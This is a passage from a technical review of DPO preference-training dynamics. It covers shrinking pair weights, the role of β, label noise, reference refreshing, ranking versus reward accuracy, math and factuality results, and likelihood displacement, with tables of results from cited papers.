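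This calculation assumes that every pair carries both labels in fixed proportions. When each pair has only one label, the balance depends on the model giving similar pairs similar margins. A model with enough capacity could memorize the wrong labels, and the margins on those pairs could grow without limit in the wrong direction.

### What happened in training runs

To test the noise formula, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark. Each problem had a verified correct answer and an incorrect one. They set β to 0.1, flipped some labels and measured the log-ratio gain at the end of training. The original formula predicted resting points that were much too low, so they divided β by 4.4, a constant fitted to the run without noise. The predictions below apply the formula with each value of β.

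| Flipped labels | Predicted gain, β = 0.1 | Predicted gain, β/4.4 | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | no limit | no limit | 1,041 |
| 5% | 29 | 130 | 114 |
| 10% | 22 | 97 | 97 |
| 20% | 14 | 61 | 64 |

The drop from 1,041 to 114 matches the theory, and 10% noise also cut the final gain sharply on two larger sets of mathematics problems and a smaller set of programming problems. But four clean runs that differed only in random seed ended with gains between 152 and 2,219 after 1,000 steps, so the near-perfect match at 10% noise may be partly luck. The constant also changed with the dataset, from β/4.4 to about β/1.9 at full scale.

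The evidence on the speed of growth is weaker. In a run of 2,000 steps, the gain reached 1,540 and the one-pair curve fitted the trajectory with an $R^2$ of 0.85. Yet a gain of 1,041 at β = 0.1 is a reward margin of 104, which would take about $10^{45}$ units of $1/\beta^2$ by the formula above, or about 19 billion with the fitted constant. The optimizer, AdamW, probably explains part of this discrepancy. It divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so when the whole gradient shrinks, the steps shrink much less. Xu and colleagues therefore claim only that DPO's margin has no limit and IPO's has one, and make no claim about the rate per training step. Six other models fitted that pattern, with final gains of 204 to 629 under DPO and 0.5 to 7.2 under IPO, although no finite run can show that a margin would grow forever.

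Developers can deliberately create a resting point with *label smoothing*, which treats every label as having a small chance of being wrong. Its effect on quality was small and depended on the method. Smoothing DPO's labels lowered its IFEval score by an average of 1.0 points across three models. For SimPO, the variant without a reference model, 5% smoothing raised the score by 1.1 points. On a dataset of 60,000 pairs, raising SimPO's smoothing from 1% to 20% cut the final margin from 1,605 to 341, but the best accuracy stayed between 49% and 52%.

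### Why beta changes the speed

β multiplies the gradient, so a small β slows the policy's move away from the reference model, even though it is supposed to let the policy move further by weakening the KL penalty. By the one-pair formula, a log-ratio gain of 20 takes about 4,200 units of time at β = 0.01, 840 at β = 0.1 and 88,000 at β = 0.5. At β = 0.01 the gradient is weak from the start, and at β = 0.5 the sigmoid saturates long before the gain reaches 20.

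Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, turned this into a rule for where training stops. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gain $g$ has size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)$. Kruzhilov assumes that learning on a pair effectively ends once this falls below a tolerance τ, which stands for gradient noise, the decay of the learning rate and the finite length of the run. Setting the two equal gives

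$$g = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

The gradient is largest at the start, where it equals β/2. If β is at most 2τ, it is already at or below the tolerance and the model learns nothing. With τ = 0.01 the rule gives:

| Beta | Gradient at the start | Log-ratio gain at the stop | Reward margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 27.7 | 1.4 | 0.223 |
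| 0.1 | 0.05 | 22.0 | 2.2 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 0.020 |

The gain is largest when β is about 4.6 times τ, or 0.046 here. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.05 would move the policy further, as the KL argument suggests, but lowering it again to 0.02 would stop training altogether. The loss is a poor measure of how far the pairs have moved, because the run with the lowest loss moved its pairs much less than the runs at β = 0.05 and 0.1.

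Kruzhilov tested the rule on Qwen3-4B with plain stochastic gradient descent, which, unlike AdamW, does not rescale its steps. Over a twentyfold range of β, the first gradient of each run was proportional to β to within about 2%. The final KL divergence from the reference model was 0.83 per token at β = 0.002 but only 0.54 at β = 0.01, and the runs with the smallest values of β barely moved from the reference model. Fitting the rule to a denser sweep gave a τ of about 0.0006. Because that value was fitted to the same runs, the test supports the general shape of the curve more than its exact position.

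Most developers use AdamW, which cancels constant factors in the gradient, including beta. Kruzhilov estimates that the cancellation is almost complete for betas between 0.01 and 0.2. In AdamW runs, the dead zone appeared at betas of one millionth and below, while a run at 0.001 learned normally, so a small beta is unlikely to stall training at common settings. Kruzhilov also proposes dividing the loss by beta, which removes the factor without changing the optimum. With plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to changing the learning rate, and Kruzhilov does not claim that it produces a better model.

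*Reveal the Mystery of DPO* concludes that a smaller beta speeds up convergence, which seems to contradict the dead zone. Its theorem gives an upper bound on the squared gradient, with one term proportional to β². A small gradient normally indicates that training is close to a solution, but as beta approaches zero, the DPO loss becomes flat everywhere, so the gradient is small even for a model that has learned nothing.

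### How hard pairs come to dominate

A language model learns thousands of pairs with the same parameters, so each pair's gain depends on the updates from all the others. For $N$ pairs, Xu and colleagues derive

$$\frac{dg_j}{dt} = \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_i \sigma(-m_i)\,\langle\nabla g_j,\nabla g_i\rangle$$

The inner product measures how much an update for pair $i$ helps or harms pair $j$. Since the weight $\sigma(-m_i)$ shrinks as the model learns pair $i$, the unlearned pairs gradually come to account for most of the sum.

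Suppose 90 of 100 pairs have reached a margin of 4 and the other 10 are still at 0. The 10 hard pairs account for 76% of the total weight, and their share rises to 96% once the easy pairs reach a margin of 6. AdamW cannot correct this imbalance because it rescales the gradient only after the contributions from all the pairs have been combined. This concentration is useful if the model still needs to learn something from the hard pairs, but some of them may be hard because their labels are wrong.

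If the inner product is negative, learning a hard pair also pushes an easy pair's margin back down. The easy pair's weight then rises, which limits the drop. To look for such reversals, Xu and colleagues tracked 50 hard examples during training on 11,600 MATH pairs and counted how many rose above a gain of 100 and later fell below it. They also varied the strength of the push against rejected responses because, under their theory, a stronger push concentrates the gradient faster. The count was 9 at half strength, 45 at 70% and 4 at full strength, which is ordinary DPO. Concentration alone does not explain why reversals were so rare at full strength. Ordinary DPO's final accuracy on these examples also varied with the seed, from 82% to 98%.

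### Refreshing the reference model

The simplest way to restore the signal is to replace the reference model with a copy of the current policy. This resets every log-ratio gain to 0 and every weight to one half. Xu and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on mathematics pairs the model had generated itself.

| Reference model | Best accuracy on preference pairs |
|---|---|
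| Frozen throughout | 50% |
| Refreshed every 2,000 steps | 68% |
| Refreshed every 1,000 steps | 71% |
| Refreshed every 500 steps | 71% |
| Refreshed every 200 steps | 73% |
| None (SimPO) | 75% |

The improvement is large, and it grows with more frequent refreshes. However, a refresh also removes the penalty for all the movement so far, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from a stronger signal and how much from a weaker tie to the original model. The target also shifts towards giving only the highest-reward response, as it does when the reference moves in repeated rounds of DPO. In one comparison, SimPO, which has no reference, diverged from its starting point 82 times as much as DPO did.

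### Controlling the signal during training

Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, keep the signal up by adjusting beta. After each batch, their method compares the average reward margin with a target $m^*$ and updates

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\,\exp\big[-\eta\,(\beta \bar g - m^*)\big]$$

where $\bar g$ is the batch's average log-ratio gain and η sets the speed of adjustment. If the margin is above the target, beta falls, which brings the margin down and the weight up. A target of 0.4, which they used when comparing starting values of beta, corresponds to a weight of about 0.4. Holding it there requires a beta of 0.02 once the average gain is 20, and 0.01 once it is 40.

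On AlpacaEval 2, the method raised the length-controlled win rate from 19.2% to 22.7% for Llama-3-8B and from 17.2% to 22.1% for Qwen3-8B. Fixed schedules for beta, which ignore the margin, reached at most 20.3% on the Llama model. The method also depended less on the starting value of beta. When Qu and colleagues raised that value from 0.01 to 0.8, DPO's win rate fell from 19.2% to 6.6%, while the method's fell from 22.7% to 15.2%. Correcting for the signal lost early in training raised the 15.2% to 19.7%.

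Their diagnostics make it doubtful that a vanishing gradient held DPO back. They tracked the product $\sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)$, which is 0.25 at the start and approaches zero as the margin grows. After the first 83 steps, it averaged 0.237 under DPO, which implies a weight of roughly 0.39 for a typical pair. Meanwhile, the norm of the full gradient tripled, from 30 to 90. The weight had shrunk a little, but the rest of the gradient, which depends on how sensitive the log-probabilities are to the parameters, had grown more than enough to offset this. The lower beta also weakens the tie to the reference model, which could explain some of the improvement.

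*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) does not change beta, but reduces the influence of rejected responses that are already very improbable. It multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate between 0 and 1, which gets smaller as the model's probabilities for that response fall. Mouiche and Bahi designed the gate mainly to stop preferred responses from losing probability, but it also shrinks the margin inside the sigmoid, so the weight fades more slowly.

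For Pythia-410M, a small open model, the average weight fell by 43.5% over the first 4,500 training examples under DPO and by about 25% with gating. Two versions of the gate slowed the decline in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, all cases where the signal faded substantially under DPO. In the eighth, LLaMA-7B on the UltraFeedback dataset, the weight fell by only 5.0% under DPO but by 6.5% or 14.3% with gating, depending on the version.

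### Whether fading is a fault

One objection to these remedies is that the weight is supposed to fade. Once the model has learned a pair, raising its margin further mostly fits the model to the particular examples in the dataset, including any labeling errors. A declining weight limits this overfitting and leaves more of each update for pairs the model hasn't learned yet.

Some evidence supports this view besides the degeneration that Rafailov and colleagues saw without the weight. In the β = 0 limit of Kruzhilov's rescaled loss, every pair keeps a weight of one half throughout training, and this version trained less stably than any version with a positive β. Larger margins are not reliably better either. On problems from the AIME mathematics contest, Xu and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.13 between margin and accuracy, and accuracy peaked at margin gains of roughly 10 to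 30, then declined.

The defense works only if a low weight means the model has learned the pair. But the weight depends on how much the gap has grown relative to the reference model, and some pairs start with the rejected answer much more likely. If the reference model favors the rejected answer by 40 in log-probability, then at β = 0.1 the weight has fallen to 0.018 by the time the two answers are equally likely.

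## Wrong rankings that DPO leaves in place

DPO can leave a wrong ranking in place when the weight on a pair shrinks before the model ranks that pair correctly. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this "premature satisfaction".

### Two ways to score the same pair

A pair's gap is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs whose gap is positive under the trained model, while reward accuracy is the share whose gap is larger than under the reference model. A pair can be correct on either measure and wrong on the other, as in these hypothetical pairs with β = 0.1.

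| | Gap, reference model | Gap, trained model | Reward margin | By reward accuracy | By ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | −10 | −4 | 0.6 | right | wrong |
| Pair B | 10 | 4 | −0.6 | wrong | right |

Training has improved the model on pair A, but the rejected response is still about 55 times more likely than the preferred one. Training has made the model worse on pair B, where the preferred response is still 55 times more likely. A developer who tracks only reward accuracy would count A as a success and B as a failure.

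In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than accuracy computed from the policy's ratio to the reference model, because users receive samples from the policy itself.

### How tuned models rank preference pairs

Chen and colleagues drew 1,000 examples from each of six preference datasets and computed the probabilities that open models gave to the responses. The datasets include HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgments on chatbot dialogues, and Alpaca Farm, which has several human votes for each pair. Four of the models had been through preference training: Zephyr 7B and Tulu 2 7B, both with DPO, and Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT. On most of the datasets, these four models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. The results also include Zephyr and Tulu 2 before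 DPO, for comparison.

| Model | HH-RLHF test set | HH-RLHF, per token | Alpaca Farm | Alpaca Farm, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr before DPO | 46.2% | 49.5% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Zephyr after DPO | 46.5% | 50.9% | 42.1% | 54.3% |
| Tulu 2 before DPO | 46.7% | 51.8% | 41.9% | 53.2% |
| Tulu 2 after DPO | 46.1% | 51.4% | 42.1% | 53.4% |

The per-token columns use the average probability per token, which partly corrects for differences in length. With or without this correction, DPO changed the score by at most 1.4 points.

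On the Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise dataset, the four tuned models ranked 75% to 80% of pairs correctly without the length correction, but Zephyr had already scored 79% before DPO. On UltraFeedback, which has four answers per prompt, all of the tuned models scored below 4%. A prompt counted as correct only if the model put all four answers in the right order, which random guessing would do about 4% of the time.

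The training data for many of these models is undocumented, so they may not have been trained on the test pairs. If they weren't, low scores could mean that preference training generalizes poorly to new pairs, and would be little evidence of whether DPO corrects the pairs it trains on.

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds for each model. They trained GPT-2 and Pythia for five epochs and Llama for one. During training, they tracked a sample of 1,000 training pairs, sorted by whether the reference model and the model being trained ranked each pair correctly.

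In the Pythia run described in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model initially ranked wrongly by the time validation loss reached its minimum. The loss had fallen steadily until then, and the average reward margin had risen even on pairs that stayed in the wrong order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only much later, when the model was already overfitting. Runs with other models and seeds reproduced the main result, but all nine runs used the same dataset.

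### The loss a wrong pair has to reach

A short proof explains why the loss can fall so far without a correction. Suppose the reference model favors the rejected response by $c$ in log-probability, and let $g$ be the gap under the trained model. The log-ratio gain is then $g + c$, and the loss on the pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(g+c)\big)$$

This expression falls steadily as $g$ rises. The ranking is correct when $g \ge 0$, and at $g = 0$ the loss equals $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. The model therefore ranks the pair correctly if and only if

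$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \le -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

If the reference model already ranks a pair correctly, $c$ is zero or negative, and any loss below log 2 (0.693) guarantees that the ranking stays correct. A pair that the reference model ranks wrongly needs a lower loss to be corrected, and the required loss falls exponentially as $\beta c$ grows beyond about 1.

Under this threshold, the pair reaches the correct order at a reward margin of $\beta c$. Substituting that margin into the one-pair time formula that Xu and colleagues derived for a reward margin starting from 0 gives the last column below, for β = 0.1.

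| Reference model's preference for the rejected response, $c$ | Loss needed | Weight on the pair at that point | Time, in units of 1/β² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 152 |
| 100 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

These times are inferred from two separate results under idealized assumptions, and neither paper tested them. Margins in real runs can grow far faster than the formula predicts. Xu and colleagues measured log-ratio gains above 1,000, which would be enough to reverse almost any wrong ranking. The ratios between the table's rows are more useful than the times themselves. If the reference model's preference is ten times as strong, the correction takes about 8,000 times as long.

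Under the same assumptions, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the correction about 80 times faster for badly misranked pairs ($c = 100$) but more than seven times slower for mildly misranked ones ($c = 10$).

For Pythia 2.8B, Chen and colleagues list training pairs from HH-RLHF with $c$ above 400. In one, a user who has been asking about VPN services says they will check a review site. The preferred response is a long paragraph on how to compare providers, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference model favors the short reply, with $c = 458$. At β = 0.1, the loss would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ to correct the order. The loss at the best checkpoint, averaged over three seeds, was 3.05, up from a starting value of 0.693, so training had moved this pair in the wrong direction.

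In a pair at the other extreme, the prompt asks whether Austria is a good place for a vacation, and the rejected response only repeats the question. The reference model favored the rejected response by just 0.28, and the loss fell to 0.19, which is easily low enough to correct the ranking.

IPO, a relative of DPO with a finite target $G$ for the log-ratio gain, has a stricter limit. At zero loss, the gain equals $G$, so every pair with $c$ above $G$ stays in the wrong order. With $G = 5$, that includes pairs the reference model gets only mildly wrong.

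### Errors that perfect optimization would keep

DPO can also leave a ranking wrong when it reaches its exact optimum. Suppose a share α of raters prefer $y_w$, and their preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The optimal policy then satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = -c + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

The first term is the reference model's preference, and the second is the correction based on the raters' votes. The ranking is right only if the correction is larger than $c$, which requires $\alpha > \sigma(\beta c)$.

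With $c = 10$ and β = 0.1, the required agreement is 73.1%. If 75% of raters prefer the better response, the correction is 11.0 and the preferred response ends up 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. If 70% prefer it, the correction is only 8.5, and the rejected response is still 4.6 times as likely as the preferred one. Lowering β to 0.01 would reduce the required agreement to 52.5% but weaken the tie to the reference model. At $c = 50$ and β = 0.1, even 99% agreement would not be enough.

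Agreement near 70% is not unusual. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, cites human agreement of 59% to 68% for UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. These figures are averages, and agreement on individual pairs can be much higher or lower.

Whether such a ranking is a mistake depends on the goal. The RLHF objective trades off raters' preferences against staying close to the reference model, so when raters only mildly prefer a response to which the reference model assigns very low probability, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ranking. DPO does not make this trade-off on data with one winner per pair, so the two methods then have different optima, as *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) shows.

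Chen and colleagues used the formula to calculate an *idealized ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs that a perfectly optimized model would rank correctly, given its reference model and the true rater proportions. The *alignment gap* is the difference between that figure and the real model's accuracy. They calculated the idealized accuracy on Alpaca Farm for five values of beta from 0.01 to 10. The table shows the median, without and with the length correction.

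| Model | Actual | Ideal | Actual, per token | Ideal, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 7B, DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gaps range from 19 to 59 percentage points, depending partly on how the calculation treats unanimous votes. Each pair had only about four raters, and when all of them agreed, Chen and colleagues set α to 99.9%. But if the true share of raters who prefer the better response were 80%, four raters would still all choose it 41% of the time. The ideal figures are therefore probably too high. They also describe a model optimized on these same pairs, which the real models may never have seen.

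DPO can create a wrong ranking even when it is optimized perfectly and the reference model has no preference. In the three-response example from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, the responses have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy has too few parameters to fit every comparison. With 10 comparisons of each pair, DPO gives the best response a probability of 48%. With 50 comparisons between the two weaker responses and 5 for each of the other pairs, that probability falls to 21%, and the best response becomes the least likely of the three. The average reward drops to 0.895, below the 1.0 expected from choosing at random.

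### Whether correct rankings matter for quality

Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to study what training does, partly because the hope of better rankings motivated many of these methods. They do not recommend it as a measure of model quality, since a model could learn to classify preference pairs perfectly and still write badly.

Response length also distorts rankings based on log-probability, because every extra token lowers a response's total. A 300-token answer averaging −1.0 per token scores −300, so it ranks below a 100-token answer that averages −1.2 and scores −120, even though the longer answer's tokens are likelier on average. Raters often prefer longer answers, which helps explain why models can rank pairs worse than chance. Averaging over tokens reduces the distortion, but nobody knows how to sample from the averaged probabilities, so it is unclear what a better per-token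 score implies about the responses users see.

A model's output can also improve without the model correcting its ranking of any pair in the dataset. The model will almost never write the exact responses in a pair, and what users see depends on the many other responses that change along with them. Chen and colleagues found evidence of this when they sampled 500 responses from a Pythia 2.8B model during DPO and had GPT-4 compare them with the reference model's. The trained model won about 63% to 66% of the time, at a stage when it had corrected few wrong rankings.

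Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in that run. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though training and test loss were still declining. On its own this is weak evidence, because a win rate from 500 responses has a standard error of about 2 points, and the win rate varied by only about 3 points over the whole run.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference model's log-ratio in the loss by a factor γ between 0 and 2. A pair is then ranked correctly once its loss falls below $-\log\sigma(\beta\gamma c)$, which equals log 2 for every pair at γ = 0. Models trained with small γ moved further from their starting weights and ranked up to about 90% of training pairs correctly, but they had lower win rates than models that had moved less. Among models with γ of 1.25 or more, which stayed closer to their starting weights, ranking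 accuracy and win rate rose and fell together. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margins too far damages writing ability acquired in pretraining, a form of over-optimization.

DPO can produce better output when it gives less weight to wrong pairs, meaning those whose implicit rewards are in the wrong order. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the DPO loss by $p^{0.05}$, where $p$ is the probability that the implicit rewards give to the preferred response. A pair with a reward margin of −4 then gets a weight of 0.64 instead of DPO's 0.98. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, this raised the win rate from 48.2% to 54.7% for Llama-3-Instruct 8B and from 20.6% to 22.5% for Mistral 7B. A version that put more emphasis on the wrong pairs did worse than DPO. These results suggest that correcting wrong pairs is not the main source of better output, and that giving more of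 the gradient to pairs the model struggles with is unlikely to help. The experiment does not measure in how many pairs the more probable response changed.

### Mistakes in mathematics

A model makes a task error when it writes a wrong answer, for example one with an arithmetic or factual mistake. Researchers measure task errors by sampling answers and checking them, without looking at how the model ranks a stored pair of answers. In 2025 and 2026, several teams tested whether DPO reduces these errors, most often in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

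Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025), in *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, applied DPO to three versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. In the basic setup, each pair consisted of two randomly chosen solutions, one with the right final answer and one with a wrong answer. Averaged over five seeds, DPO raised accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, by 0.6 to 0.8 points. On the harder MATH benchmark, it lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.1 points. Lu and colleagues suggest that, on harder problems, solutions with the right final answer often contain flawed reasoning, while a wrong answer may come from a single slip in otherwise good work.

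An automatic checker then selected rejected solutions that were nearly right. In one example, a customer pays for discounted notebooks with a $20 bill. The rejected solution correctly works out the discounted price of $10.80 but subtracts the original $12 from $20. Training on pairs like this, with extra weight on the most informative ones, raised accuracy by 1.5 to 1.9 points on MATH and 2.3 to 3.8 on GSM8K. The number of training steps was the same, so the difference came from the choice and weighting of the pairs.

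Step-DPO, a 2024 variant, addresses the same problem by comparing single steps. Both options continue the same correct partial solution, and the rejected one contains the first mistake, so training does not lower the probability of the correct steps before it. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) evaluated Step-DPO models built on four base models, including publicly released ones. Accuracy changed by −0.8 to +1.2 points on MATH and +0.1 to +1.9 on GSM8K. The paper's own method, which uses rewards for every step, gained 1.5 to 2.4 points on MATH and 1.0 to 3.7 on GSM8K.

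*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports a larger retest of Step-DPO on seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each trained on the original 10,000 step-level pairs. Accuracy changed by +0.1 to +1.4 points on MATH and −0.1 to +1.2 on GSM8K. Results varied more on two sets of unfamiliar problems. On one of them, 385 problems from Chinese university entrance exams, the changes ranged from −0.5 to +9.6 points.

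The paper also added a second training stage with 8,416 pairs in which the partial solution already contains a mistake and the preferred continuation points out and fixes it. This raised the gain over the base models to between 0.4 and 2.9 points on MATH. The second stage also added training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of learning to self-correct.

Fresh data made a larger difference. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with known answers. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and they paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. They varied how often the updated model wrote new solutions, and also tested GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each response against others for the same prompt. Each accuracy figure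 is an average over 50 solutions per problem.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| DPO, all solutions from the starting model | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| DPO, model refreshed every 100 steps | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| DPO, model refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| DPO, model refreshed every step | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
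| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Offline DPO removed about 12% of the errors on Math500, and refreshing the model every 100 steps removed about 22%. More frequent refreshes brought no clear further benefit. Chen and colleagues had recommended on-policy and iterative variants because of their ranking results, but the gain here could have another cause, such as practice on the model's current mistakes. Accuracy on sampled solutions does not show whether the stored pairs also changed order.

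The effect of DPO also depends on the kind of preference used in training. Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO on ordinary chat prompts, with a learned reward model as the judge. The model's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark where judges rate answers to difficult user requests, rose from 27.8 to 50.4, but its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%.

### Mistakes of fact

Training a model to rank factual answers as labelled can make it worse if the label is wrong. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* that judges may reward fluency and confidence over accuracy. If a judge prefers a false answer for its fluency or confidence, a model that learns this ranking learns to prefer the false answer too.

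F-DPO, a variant of DPO, swaps the labels whenever the preferred response is less factual than the rejected one, and requires a larger margin when only one of the two is factual. Across seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, it led to fewer false statements than standard DPO. For Qwen3-8B, it cut the hallucination rate from 0.424 to 0.084.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) built its preference pairs directly from fact checks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 10 long answers to each question, and an automatic system called VeriScore split them into claims and checked each claim against web search results. In each pair, the preferred answer had the larger share of supported claims, and the two answers had to be within 10% of each other in length. This produced 3,700 pairs. Before DPO, the model learned to reason before replying by training on a separate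 set of its most accurate answers.

| Model | Supported claims, share | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| After DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO instead of DPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The results are averages over six benchmarks. DPO reduced the share of unsupported claims from 44.1% to 32.2% without making the answers less detailed, but a GPT-4o judge preferred the original model's answers most of the time. GRPO was almost equally accurate and kept its answers helpful. But its reward included a bonus for beating the original model's answer, and DPO's pairs had no such signal. When the team trained GRPO on factual accuracy alone, its win rate fell to 43.5%. Much of DPO's loss in helpfulness may therefore come from what the pairs rewarded.

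## When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, so the loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* and define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the training data while the loss also falls. This differs from failing to correct a wrong ranking, because the model may still rank the pairs correctly.

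Probabilities sum to 1, so when both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses must gain it. The displacement is *benign* if those other responses are about as good as the preferred one, for example because they paraphrase it, and *catastrophic* if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

### A case with three tokens

A language model turns the text so far into a vector, the *hidden state*, and has an *output vector* for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of its output vector and the hidden state. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and normalizes them into probabilities.

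In a hypothetical example, a model can answer only No, Never or Yes, and DPO trains it to prefer No to Never. Training moves only the hidden state and keeps the output vectors fixed. The score gap between No and Never widens fastest when the hidden state moves along the difference between their output vectors, which is (−1, 0.2) − (−1.5, 0) = (0.5, 0.2). This move changes each token's score by the inner product of its output vector with (0.5, 0.2). Subtracting the probability-weighted average of these changes, −0.43, from each one gives the change in that token's log-probability.

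| Token | Output vector | Probability at the start | Change in score | Change in log-probability | Probability after five units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (−1, 0.2) | 0.90 | −0.46 | −0.03 | 0.13 |
| Never | (−1.5, 0) | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.32 | 0.002 |
| Yes | (1, 0) | 0.05 | +0.50 | +0.93 | 0.87 |

The two columns of changes give rates at the start of training, per unit of movement along (0.5, 0.2). The gap between No and Never grows by 0.29 per unit, as intended, but the probability goes to Yes. No and Never have similar output vectors, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share. The difference points away from Never, and therefore towards Yes.

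After five units, the model answers Yes 87% of the time. At β = 0.1, the loss has fallen only from 0.693 to 0.623, so training would continue in the same direction.

### A score for risky pairs

The same thing can happen with responses of any length. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses with respect to the model's parameters. A small DPO step on the pair changes the preferred response's log-probability in proportion to

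$$\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle$$

The preferred response therefore loses probability whenever the overlap between its gradient and the rejected response's gradient exceeds the squared length of its own gradient. In the three-token case, the overlap is 0.040 and the squared length is only 0.006. The gradient for No is short because No already has a probability of 0.90, which leaves little room to rise.

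Computing two full gradients for every pair would be expensive, so Razin and colleagues looked for a cheaper measure. They treated the hidden states and output vectors as free parameters and derived how fast the preferred response's log-probability changes. For responses of several tokens, the result depends on inner products between hidden states, each multiplied by a coefficient. These coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets they checked. Setting them all to 1 gives the *centered hidden embedding similarity*, or CHES:

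$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \|H_w\|^2, \qquad H_w = \sum_{k} h(x, y_{w,<k}), \qquad H_l = \sum_{k} h(x, y_{l,<k})$$

Here $h(x, y_{<k})$ is the hidden state from which the model predicts the $k$-th token of a response. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. Scoring a dataset takes one forward pass over it and requires no training.

The raw score depends on the lengths of the two responses. If every hidden state were the same vector of length 1, a pair with a preferred response of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 150 would score 100 × 150 − 100² = 5,000. With the lengths swapped, it would score −7,500. A length-normalized version averages the hidden states instead of summing them, so both pairs would score 0.

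### From single tokens to lost refusals

Razin and colleagues first looked for displacement in the simplest setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model used a single token to say whether it agreed. After one epoch of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table shows some of the results, giving each preferred token's probability at the start and after its largest drop, averaged over ten prompts.

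| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of Yes |

The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 in every run. The largest drop was harmless, because the probability moved to variants such as "yes" in lower case. The harmful shifts occurred when the two tokens in the pair were close in meaning. Researchers had previously attributed the drop to limited model capacity, interference between many examples, long responses or the fine-tuning stage. None of these is necessary, since the drop occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model on one example with one-token answers, and also in models without the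 fine-tuning stage.

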